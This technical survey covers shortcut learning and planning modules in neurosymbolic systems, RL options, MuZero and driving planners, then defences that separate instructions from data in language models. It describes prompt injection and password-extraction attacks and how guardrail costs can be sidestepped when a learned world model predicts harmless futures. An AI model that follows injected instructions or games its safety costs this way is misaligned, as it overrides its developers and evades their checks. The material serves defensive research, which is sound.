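A designer can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that takes the rules and the intended map and checks that the map satisfies the rules. The program then searches for any other map that also satisfies them. If there is none, the rules admit only the intended meaning.

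One of their examples has four images, of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. If the network must use each digit once, eight maps from images to digits satisfy the rules. Fixing the second image as 1 leaves two maps, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the correct one.

Takemura and colleagues prove that the rules can determine a single reading only if no two symbols can trade places, but show that this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose three images must show consecutive values from 0, 1 and 2, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, even though swapping any two values in any of them breaks a rule.

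They ran the full search on eight benchmarks, stopping at 10,000 maps. These are some of the results:

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if all values must differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Same-parity sums | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

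The only shortcut for XOR is swapping 0 and 1. The last column needs care, because ordinary training doesn't force a network to give different digits different values. In the second task, the sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can get all four right by reading both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2. The figures for CLE4EVR and driving come from a handful of artificial examples, so a full training set might rule out many of those maps.

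Deciding whether a rule set allows only one map is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but in these experiments the capped search took less than a second even with 21 outputs. Removing the shortcuts was harder. The researchers' repair program finds a shortcut, fixes one output to its correct value, and repeats. For BDD-OIA, it had to fix all 21 outputs. For a second driving benchmark, both this program and one that chose outputs at random failed.

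### Labelling the symbols

Labels for the symbols are the most direct remedy, but removing every shortcut can take a great many of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* gives formulas for this, both for labels alone and for labels with reconstruction, in which a second network has to redraw the input from the symbols. In the three-bit task, four combinations lead to each answer. If the network sees all three bits at once, the number of maps that fit, including the correct one, is:

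| Labelled combinations per answer | Labels only | Labels and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Labels alone narrow the possible maps to one only when they cover all eight combinations. The driving task has 21 yes-or-no symbols, which give about two million combinations, although traffic rules make some of them impossible.

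A network that reads each object separately needs far fewer labels, because a labelled 4 helps with every pair that contains a 4. Galván-López and colleagues used one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies of it. Their network compares each new image with these examples, and training favours whichever permitted combination resembles them most. The network identified 96% of digits correctly on same-parity sums, compared with 27% for a related method without labelled examples. On small sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. The method relies on the network representing images of the same symbol similarly, which is easier with digits than with road scenes.

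The results of Marconato and colleagues on same-parity sums were less encouraging. They tried labels, reconstruction, and a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often. These are the F1 scores for the symbols:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
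| Labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy worked well on its own, and the best combination depended on the system. Semantic Loss did worst with the full set of remedies, probably because it has an extra learned layer that predicts the answer, which leaves its symbols less constrained.

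### Reconstruction, separate objects and extra tasks

Reconstruction rules out maps that give two digits the same symbol. If the first network reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the second network doesn't have enough information to draw the right digit. But the second network can learn to draw a 5 whenever it receives the symbol 6, so reconstruction doesn't stop the first network from swapping symbols. Of the 35 shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues found for same-parity sums, one gives every digit a different value, so even perfect reconstruction wouldn't rule it out. Street scenes are also much harder to reconstruct than digits.

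Processing objects separately prevents the network from confusing one object with another. In the driving task, suppose the "red light" output depended only on traffic lights and the "pedestrian" output only on people. An empty road would force both outputs to be 0, and a red light or a person alone would force the matching output to be 1, so the rule would admit only the correct map. But something has to find the lights and the people first, and if that is another learned detector, it adds its own errors. A network that reads each digit separately can also still misread it, as in the same-parity sums.

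Training on several tasks with the same symbols adds rules that a map must satisfy. With the earlier sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the old shortcut fails if the system must also tell whether the first digit is larger. However, reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 fits both tasks. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* recommends adding multiplication instead of the comparison, and states that only the correct map then remains. But a map that swaps 4 and 5 also remains, because the swap changes neither their sum nor their product. Only the correct map fits when the system must give the sum, the product and the comparison.

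In Marconato and colleagues' experiments on a small set of digit pairs, all three systems scored 0.0 on symbols when they learned addition alone and between 98.3 and 99.8 when they learned both addition and multiplication. The practical limitation is that somebody has to find a second task that separates the right symbols and collect answers for it.

### Uncertainty over symbols

When some shortcuts remain, a system can still indicate which symbols are unreliable. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and rewards them for solving the task with different symbols. One network might report pedestrians as red lights while another reports red lights as pedestrians, but all of them have to recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs therefore gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. Averaging doesn't correct the wrong symbols, and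 agreement between the networks doesn't prove that a symbol is right. However, the confidence levels help people decide which symbols to label, which reduced the number of labels needed in experiments with bears.

A single ordinary network usually can't express this uncertainty, because it gives each symbol an independent probability. Consider XOR again, with a 1 followed by a 0. The correct map and the swap fit the data equally well, so the ideal output would give probability 0.5 to (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1). But independent probabilities of 0.5 for each digit give 0.25 to each of the four pairs, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. The uncertain network therefore has a higher loss than one that is completely confident in either map, so training pushes it towards confidence in one of them, even if that map is wrong.

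## Separate planners in agents, games and driving

Fixed rules over learned symbols judge the situation an agent is in now. A planner also has to judge situations that don't exist yet, so it needs a way to predict what each action would lead to. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes giving that prediction its own module and writing the limits on behaviour into another. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out the architecture, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules. The cost module has two parts, which are listed separately here:

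| Module | Job | Learned or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | estimates the current state of the world | learned |
| World model | predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions | learned |
| Intrinsic cost | measures immediate harm, including broken behavioural limits | fixed |
| Critic | predicts the intrinsic cost further ahead | learned |
| Actor | looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | finds actions by search |
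| Short-term memory | stores states and their costs | storage |
| Configurator | prepares the other modules for a task | training method left open |

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, restates the proposal with "guardrail" costs that apply to every predicted state and a task cost that applies to the last one. If W is the world model, s₀ is the present state and a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions, the system looks for the actions that minimize

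C_task(s_T) + Σ C_guard(s_t), where s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)

The system solves this problem each time it chooses actions, so a designer could in principle impose a limit by adding a term to the sum, without retraining anything. In earlier slides, LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning."

Further training would not change the guardrail cost, because it has no weights. But it is calculated from states that learned modules predict, so it has the same weakness as fixed rules that rely on a network's symbols. Searching makes the world model's errors matter more. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 possible routes that are faster than the safe one but pass too close to people, and its world model wrongly predicts a safe distance for 1% of them. About ten dangerous routes will look safe, and the search will rank them above the safe one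 because they are faster.

The fixed cost is also computed from the other modules' learned representation of the world, so if training changes that representation, the same formula may start measuring something else. Meta AI describes every module as differentiable, so gradients from the cost can flow back through the others "for planning, reasoning, or learning." In planning, these gradients change only the proposed actions. If a developer also used them to train the world model, the model could lower the cost by predicting harmless futures. LeCun mainly wants the world model to learn by predicting what happens next, which avoids this incentive.

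Some of the limits people care about may be learned rather than fixed. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), the fixed intrinsic cost covers basic needs such as avoiding pain, while culture, norms and other people influence the system through the learned critic.

### Options and when to hand back control

In reinforcement learning, an option is a small policy for a stretch of behaviour, such as walking to a door, together with a rule for when to stop. A higher-level policy picks an option, the option chooses individual moves until it stops, and then the higher-level policy picks again. The higher level resembles a planner, and the options resemble executors. In option-critic, a method that Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017, the higher-level policy, the options and their stopping rules all learn from the return, which is the total reward with later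 rewards counting for less.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, explain why the return gives an option no reason to last. An agent can reach the highest possible return by choosing each move separately, so long options are never necessary. The training formula reflects this. Let Q(s, o) be the value of carrying on with option o in state s, and let V(s) be the value of choosing afresh. Training makes stopping more likely whenever the advantage

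A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

is negative. If choosing afresh means taking the best option available, carrying on can equal it but never beat it. Any small error that makes another option look better then pushes towards stopping. When Harb and colleagues trained option-critic on Atari games without a further incentive, the probability of stopping quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

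Their remedy is a deliberation cost, η, a penalty the agent receives whenever it switches options. If an option continues with probability κ at each step and γ is the discount on later rewards, its expected discounted length is 1/(1 − γκ), and the penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the discounted length is about nine steps and the penalty is 0.11η per step, compared with η for an option that always stops after one step. In the training formula, A becomes A + η, so an option tends to continue unless another is better by more than η.

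In Amidar, a maze game, the options trained with this cost lasted much longer and tended to stop at intersections, where the agent has a choice to make. The best setting varied by game. In a version that counts only the immediate cost of switching, η = 0.02 raised the score on all four games, for example from 512 to 880 on Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero. One setting of another version scored 0 on Hero. The two levels kept separate jobs because the designers added a switching cost to the objective, and they had to choose its size.

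In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) argue that the learned stopping rule adds nothing without such a penalty. They analyse the stopping rule that option-critic approaches during training, which lets an option continue only if it is worth more than the best available choice. If the higher-level policy uses the same value estimates, this condition never holds, so the rule always stops the option. Letting an option continue when tied would hardly matter, since the higher-level policy would normally pick it again.

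The stopping rule can conflict with the higher-level policy when the policy explores, meaning that it tries options that currently look worse in case they turn out better. The stopping rule may then keep the current option running and block the trial. Liu and Jing construct a case where this blocking loses at least (T − 2)/64 in reward over T steps, while the loss for an agent that always stops grows only logarithmically with T. They also give a case where blocking helps because the untried option is worse.

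They tested the rule in FourRooms, a grid of 104 cells where the agent has to reach a doorway. They compared ordinary option-critic with a version that always stops after one step, in five environments with different amounts of random movement:

| Number of options | Steps to the goal with the learned rule, compared with always stopping |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6% to 23.8% fewer |
| 4 | from 0.9% fewer to 5.0% more |
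| 8 | 11.1% to 37.0% more |

With two options, the learned rule did help in these runs, but the figures come from the last part of training, when the agents were still exploring. Liu and Jing also evaluated finished agents under a reward that penalizes every step. As the number of options rose from one to eight, the expected number of steps fell from 962.5 to 117.4 with the learned rule and from 963.2 to 122.5 when every option stopped after one step, with no reliable difference between the two. Adding options helped about as much when no option lasted more than one step, so the improvement does not by itself support the idea of long-lasting behaviours. With small neural networks in continuous versions of the task, the learned rule had no consistent effect.

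The extra options compensated for a fault in how each option learned its moves. The standard settings multiply any apparent advantage by 250 before it affects the choice of move, so an option often commits to the first move that looks good in a cell and stops learning there. In one environment, a typical option was stuck on a wrong move in about 59% of cells, whether there were eight options or one. But all eight were stuck in the same cell only 3.9% of the time, so the higher-level policy usually had a working option to pick.

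Liu and Jing then repaired the fault by making the agent choose a random move 10% of the time during the second half of training. With a single option, the agent went from 307 steps to 55, about the same as with eight options and no repair (56). The hierarchy had seemed to help because it hid a problem that a simpler change could fix. FourRooms is tiny, and the proofs cover only stopping rules that learn from the return alone, so they don't rule out a benefit from the deliberation cost.

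### MuZero's model of the game

MuZero's search procedure is hand-written code, so training can't remove it the way it shortened the options. Training determines the model that the search uses. One network turns the present position into a list of numbers, a second predicts the next list and the reward after an imagined move, and a third estimates from each list how good the position is (its value) and which moves are promising (the policy prior).

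Training unrolls this model for several imagined steps and scores its predictions of reward, value and policy, but never predictions of what the board or screen will look like. The model only needs to be value-equivalent, meaning that it gives the right total reward for each course of action. This is efficient because the model can ignore visual details that don't affect reward, but it could also ignore something that a designer later wants a guardrail to cover, if the original reward never depended on it.

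In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model at least predicts rewards accurately. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

For an agent's own behaviour, predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but errors grew as the predictions reached further ahead. He and colleagues ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and found larger errors for the less likely ones. They also tested how well a model from early in training could evaluate the better policy that the same agent would learn later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, its errors were large. Such errors limit planning, because a search can't find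 a better policy if the model assigns that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because that test covered only five steps.

The search compensates by mostly staying with familiar moves. At each point it explores the action a with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N / (1 + N_a)

Here z is the model's state, Q is the estimated value of the action, π is the policy prior, N is the total number of visits to this state's actions, N_a is the number of visits to this action, and c is about 1.25. After 100 visits, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 6.3, while one with a prior of 0.01 gets about 0.13. Because the prior is trained on the agent's own past searches, it favours actions like those in the training data, where the model is more accurate.

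To see how much depended on the learned prior, He and colleagues gave every action an equal prior. They also replaced the separate value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would reflect the model itself. In Cart Pole, the search still worked somewhat, but much worse than a search using the environment's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the learned prior restored, the search improved on the prior alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never in Breakout.

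The complete MuZero system, with its value estimates, performed substantially better when it searched than when it followed the prior alone. So the planner was useful, but its success depended on another network having already learned which plans to consider. He et al. speculate that the model mainly helps the networks represent values and policies, and that finding new plans is a secondary use.

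This is a problem for guardrails that work by search, because people need them most when an agent considers doing something unusual. LeCun's world models may generalize better because they learn to predict abstract features of future observations instead of rewards. He and colleagues caution that their results don't carry over directly to models trained in other ways.

### Perception and the car's own speed

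A self-driving system usually has a module that perceives the road, one that predicts how other road users will move, and one that plans the car's path. In end-to-end systems, these modules train together. Many end-to-end systems also give the planner the car's ego status, which is its speed, acceleration and heading. The planner needs some of this information to produce a path the car can follow, but the information could also let it plan without relying on the perception module.

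Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a small network called Ego-MLP that sees nothing outside the car. It receives only the ego status and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two full systems, UniAD and VAD, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The test is open-loop, meaning that it compares each planned path with what the human driver did, and the system's decisions never affect what happens next. These are averages over the next three seconds:

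| System | Distance from the human's path | Collisions | Collisions with the curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, ego status in planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, ego status in planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, no ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, no ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Continue straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

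On the two usual measures, distance and collisions, Ego-MLP matched the systems that could see the road, though it could not. One reason is that 73.9% of the data is straight-ahead driving. On the measure Li and colleagues added, shown in the last column, the full systems with ego status hit the curb less often than Ego-MLP did, which shows some benefit from seeing the road.

A system might match Ego-MLP's score while still relying on its cameras, so Li and colleagues also replaced every camera image given to VAD with a blank one. VAD's ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its average distance from the human's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They describe the planning as largely unaffected, which is fair for distance. But the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and curb collisions rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the planner had been getting useful information from perception.

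False speeds had a far greater effect. Halving the reported speed raised the distance to 3.19 metres, and reporting a speed of 100 metres per second raised it to 208 metres, even though the images were unchanged. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-image result, because a good planner should also respond to the car's speed. But a planner that made full use of its cameras might detect from the images that the car wasn't moving at 100 metres per second.

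Perception mattered more in turns. Li and colleagues trained a simple planner without ego status and then added the task of mapping the road. This lowered the collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but raised it on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91%. Because turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, the planner without the mapping task had the lower average collision rate.

### Separating the two inputs

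In November 2025, Tang, Feng and colleagues, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), proposed an architectural remedy called AdaptiveAD. Its first branch perceives the scene and makes a plan without using ego status to build its overhead view of the road. Its second branch uses ego status, and a further module combines the two plans. Tang and colleagues retrained VAD for comparison, so its figures differ from those above. These are average distances from the human's path:

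| Reported speed | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

AdaptiveAD is more accurate at every speed. Tang and colleagues conclude that it relies much less on ego status, but the table supports this mainly at the unrealistic speed of 100 metres per second. In both systems, a reported speed of zero multiplies the error by about nine, and halving the speed multiplies it by about five. In a closed-loop simulator, where the system's actions affect what happens next, a false speed of zero cut VAD's driving score from 44.4 to 14.6 and AdaptiveAD's from 49.5 to 19.9. AdaptiveAD kept a somewhat larger share of its score but still lost more than half.

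The division leaves the shortcut available in two places. The module that combines the plans still receives the plan based on ego status and can learn to favour it. Ego status may also leak into the other branch, which learns to imitate the overhead view of the branch that uses ego status. That view corrects for the car's motion, so the imitation could pass on information about it. A stop-gradient keeps the imitation from changing the branch being imitated but doesn't prevent such a leak. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but argue from the design that any leakage is negligible, for instance because the imitation concentrates on areas containing other road users.

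Separating the branches seemed to help with safety. When Tang and colleagues added their features one at a time, the two-branch design alone lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%, while the distance from the human's path rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.62 metres. The later gain in accuracy came from other additions, such as imitation between the branches.

### Planning without a planning module

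A network without a planning module might still do a lot of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

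The agent is a recurrent network with no separate world model or search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps. Earlier researchers had found that agents of this type solve more puzzles when they get extra time before moving. That suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

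Bush and colleagues first used probes to look for plans in the agent's memory. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, and did much better than a similar probe that read the board directly. Drawn as arrows, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when the first version wouldn't work.

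They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a puzzle. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those steps, as they should if the agent was still working out a plan.

To find out whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

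| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The experimenters blocked the short route again at every step, so the success rates alone might reflect repeated steering rather than a new plan. But in the illustrated examples, the arrows for the rest of the route also changed, including on squares the experimenters hadn't altered. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when the probes could decode its plans well.

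This is strong evidence that the agent's internal plans influence its moves. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from examples. The network's design probably made planning easier to learn, because its memory is laid out like the board and it can run several steps of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network on Sokoban, and in a similar recurrent agent on a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

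### What the label establishes

The label "planner" on a module shows where the designer expected planning to happen. If the code sends every action through a search, then a search does take place, but it may not make the important choices, and other modules may plan too. To find out, a developer would have to disable the search and see which abilities remain, change the planner's inputs one at a time, and look for plans in the other modules, checking that altering those plans alters the behaviour. Likewise, a language model given the role of executor may be perfectly capable of planning.

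Where planning happens matters in a design like LeCun's, because the guardrails apply only to the futures that the search examines. Suppose a developer speeds up the search by having a learned network propose the actions, and that network plans twenty moves ahead like a good Sokoban player. If the search looks only five moves ahead, the fixed cost can reject a plan that breaks a limit on the third move, but not one whose harmless early moves make a violation unavoidable on the fifteenth. The critic is supposed to cover that gap by predicting later costs, but it is also learned, so the accuracy of its predictions depends on its training.

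## Separate streams for instructions, data and thoughts in one model

A single language model has few places where one job, such as planning, can be separated from another, such as acting. The developer's instructions, an email to be summarised and the model's own reasoning all form one sequence of tokens, which the same weights process. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to build divisions inside the model.

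### Why an ordinary model has no boundary

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states the problem formally. Let s be the developer's trusted instructions and u the untrusted text. An application joins them end to end, and one function E turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The model f then gives a probability to each possible action, such as writing a word or using a tool:

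p(action) = f(E(s ‖ u))

The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. After embedding, the token has no label showing where it came from.

Databases had a similar weakness, because text typed into a web form could run as a command. Parameterised queries solved this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets such text as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token. He therefore recommends using controls outside the model to limit what the whole system can do.

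Chat models receive special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These markers are in the same sequence as all the other tokens, and the model has to learn what they imply for the text between them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes to show that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on the style of a text than on its role markers.

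### What models learn instead of roles

A model can resist hostile instructions without distinguishing who wrote them. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with examples based on an existing security method. They then tested it in situations where the developer had told it to refuse certain requests. They added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message or to the developer's instructions. A model that recognises roles should refuse only in the first case, since the developer is entitled to change the rules. The fine-tuning was supposed to teach this difference but made the model less sensitive to it. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second, compared with 100% and 74% without the fine-tuning.

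The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the developer asks the model to predict whether the answer to a question will be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should answer "Hypothetical" rather than discuss immortality. The fine-tuned model resisted many attacks of kinds it had not been trained on, but it relied partly on two shortcuts.

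One was the type of task. The model had learned to obey certain kinds of request, such as grammar checking, whichever role they appeared in, so its outputs stayed largely the same when the researchers swapped the contents of the two roles. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its success from 33% to 96% on a test of keeping its instructions secret, and from 33% to 72% on a test of sticking to its task.

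The improved model instead treated the words nearest the start of the prompt as the instructions. Adding a few harmless general sentences before the developer's main instruction cut the model's accuracy on one diagnostic test from 100% to below 50%. Adding sentences after the instruction generally did much less damage. Inserting blank tokens also caused the failure, as did changing only the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens, so distance from the start was enough to cause it.

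More varied training data reduces each shortcut once somebody has found it, but Wang and colleagues expect new ones to keep appearing. So they strengthen a signal that always goes with the role, by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the developer's text and the user's. With a gap of 512, if the developer's last token is number 8, the user's first is number 521 instead of 9. On the original training data, the gap raised success from 33% to 62% on the secrecy test, but only from 33% to 37% on the other test. The swapped examples had helped much more on both tests. The gap is therefore a poor substitute for better data, though models trained with both coped better with the extra sentences than models without the gap.

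### Rotating the data

A position gap marks the border between two roles. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the role into every token's embedding. The application's code labels each token as instruction or data, according to its source. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the program splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

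(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, (3, 1, −2, 4) becomes (−1, 3, −4, −2). The result has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. The same rotation applies to every data token's embedding, so the distances between them don't change. If "cat" and "kitten" have similar embeddings in an instruction, their embeddings in a document are equally similar. This lets the model reuse what it has already learned about words, although it needs some fine-tuning to work with the rotated embeddings. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights.

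Someone who writes a malicious email can't change how the program rotates it, so the label is as reliable as the code that assigns it. But the model still has to learn to ignore instructions labeled as data.

Zverev and colleagues tested the method on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 52,000 examples of following instructions, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained ordinary versions that had special tokens around the instructions and the data, plus a prompt explaining which was which. They also trained versions with ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data tokens.

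Their main test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data part. ASIDE improved the score by between 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 (Mistral 7B), mostly with little change in usefulness. Mistral became less likely to carry out legitimate instructions on one of two measures of usefulness, but the researchers attribute this to the measure being brittle.

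The models also became more resistant to indirect prompt injection. These are the average rates at which attacks succeeded across the six models:

| Test | Ordinary | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45% | 36% |

The results differed widely between models. On the out-of-domain version of StruQ, nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3 8B (45.3% to 7.6%) and Mistral 7B (24.3% to 10.8%). The other four models averaged about 50% with or without the rotation. When the attack came directly from the user, ASIDE lowered the average success rate by 8.6, 9.4 and 2.7 points on three tests and made no difference on a fourth.

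To see what the rotation changes inside the model, Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In the ordinary model, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ASIDE, they were 100% accurate from the embeddings onward and stayed the most accurate in later layers. With ISE, accuracy also began at 100% but fell to roughly the ordinary model's level in later layers. ISE also barely changed the average attack rates in the table, so a clear label at the input is evidently not enough if later layers don't preserve it.

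In the ordinary model, a pattern of activity that normally indicates an instruction was active on 39% of the tokens in instructions hidden in the data, compared with 15% under ASIDE.

The best evidence that the model uses the label is an experiment on 1,000 prompts with an instruction in the data. When the researchers gave only that instruction's tokens their unrotated embeddings, the model carried it out almost twice as often. The words and their positions stayed the same, so neither of the shortcuts found by Wang and colleagues can explain the difference. But the model sometimes obeyed the rotated instructions too.

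The tests cover single exchanges in which each token's role is known in advance. That suits an email application, which can treat every email as data. But a chat message can contain both a request and a pasted document, and ASIDE doesn't include a way to tell them apart.

### Parallel streams

In May 2026, a more radical design gave each role its own sequence of tokens. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, mainly wanted models that can read, think and write at the same time, but they also expected separate streams to make models safer and easier to monitor. The design works as follows:

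1. At each step, every stream has room for one token. Text from outside fills the input streams, the model fills the output streams, and any slot can stay blank.
2. The program adds a learned vector e_h to every token in stream h, so the network receives x = Embed(token) + e_h.
3. Each stream numbers its own positions from zero. The developer's first word and the user's first word therefore have the same position number, which takes away one of the shortcuts described above.
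4. A mask controls what each token can draw on. A token at step t can attend to a token at step τ, in any stream, only if τ < t.
5. One pass through the network predicts the next token of every output stream.

If a model has separate streams for the user's input, its own thoughts and its answer, the fifth word of the answer can draw on the first four words of all three streams. To speed up training, the method also lets some tokens draw on others from the same step, which Su and colleagues consider harmless.

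These streams are separate but not isolated. The mask hides only what hasn't happened yet, so hostile text in the user's stream can affect the answer one step later. The streams also share all the network's weights except the vectors that identify each stream. Su and colleagues write that malicious user text "structurally cannot override system-level instructions", but the mask doesn't prevent such text from doing so. They mention one-way connections and partial isolation as possible future designs, which would limit access between streams.

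For the security tests, they fine-tuned two models on ordinary instruction data that they had rearranged into streams. The control models learned from the same data joined into a single stream, so the comparison isolates the format well. These are the rates at which attacks succeeded, with the variation reported for three random seeds:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, several | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, several |
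|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, in-domain | 76.0% ± 0.5 | 42.2% ± 0.4 | 80.7% ± 0.9 | 41.9% ± 1.0 |
| TensorTrust | 75.6% ± 2.0 | 54.8% ± 4.5 | 74.6% ± 0.9 | 47.1% ± 1.4 |
| Gandalf | 97.6% ± 0.7 | 96.2% ± 0.7 | 98.8% ± 2.7 | 95.7% ± 1.5 |

The fall on StruQ is large, but 42% of the attacks still worked, which contradicts the claim that user text can't override the developer. On Gandalf, the streams hardly helped. That test consists of 140 attempts to get a password that the developer has told the model to keep secret, so a difference of 1.4 points is about two attempts. Identifying the speaker may be less useful here because the user is allowed to ask questions, and the model has to determine which answers would give the password away.

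It isn't clear how much of the improvement on StruQ requires parallel streams. ASIDE used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a version of the same training data, and lowered the attack rate on this test from 60.3% to 34.7%, a 42% reduction compared with 44% for the streams. The two studies trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that labelling each token well might provide much of the benefit in an ordinary single sequence.

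The type of label seems to matter, though. The stream vector e_h is similar to the learned vector in ISE, which lowered the rate on this model only to 54.3%. The separate position numbers could account for some of the difference. Su and colleagues compared several numbering schemes, but only on how well the models followed instructions.

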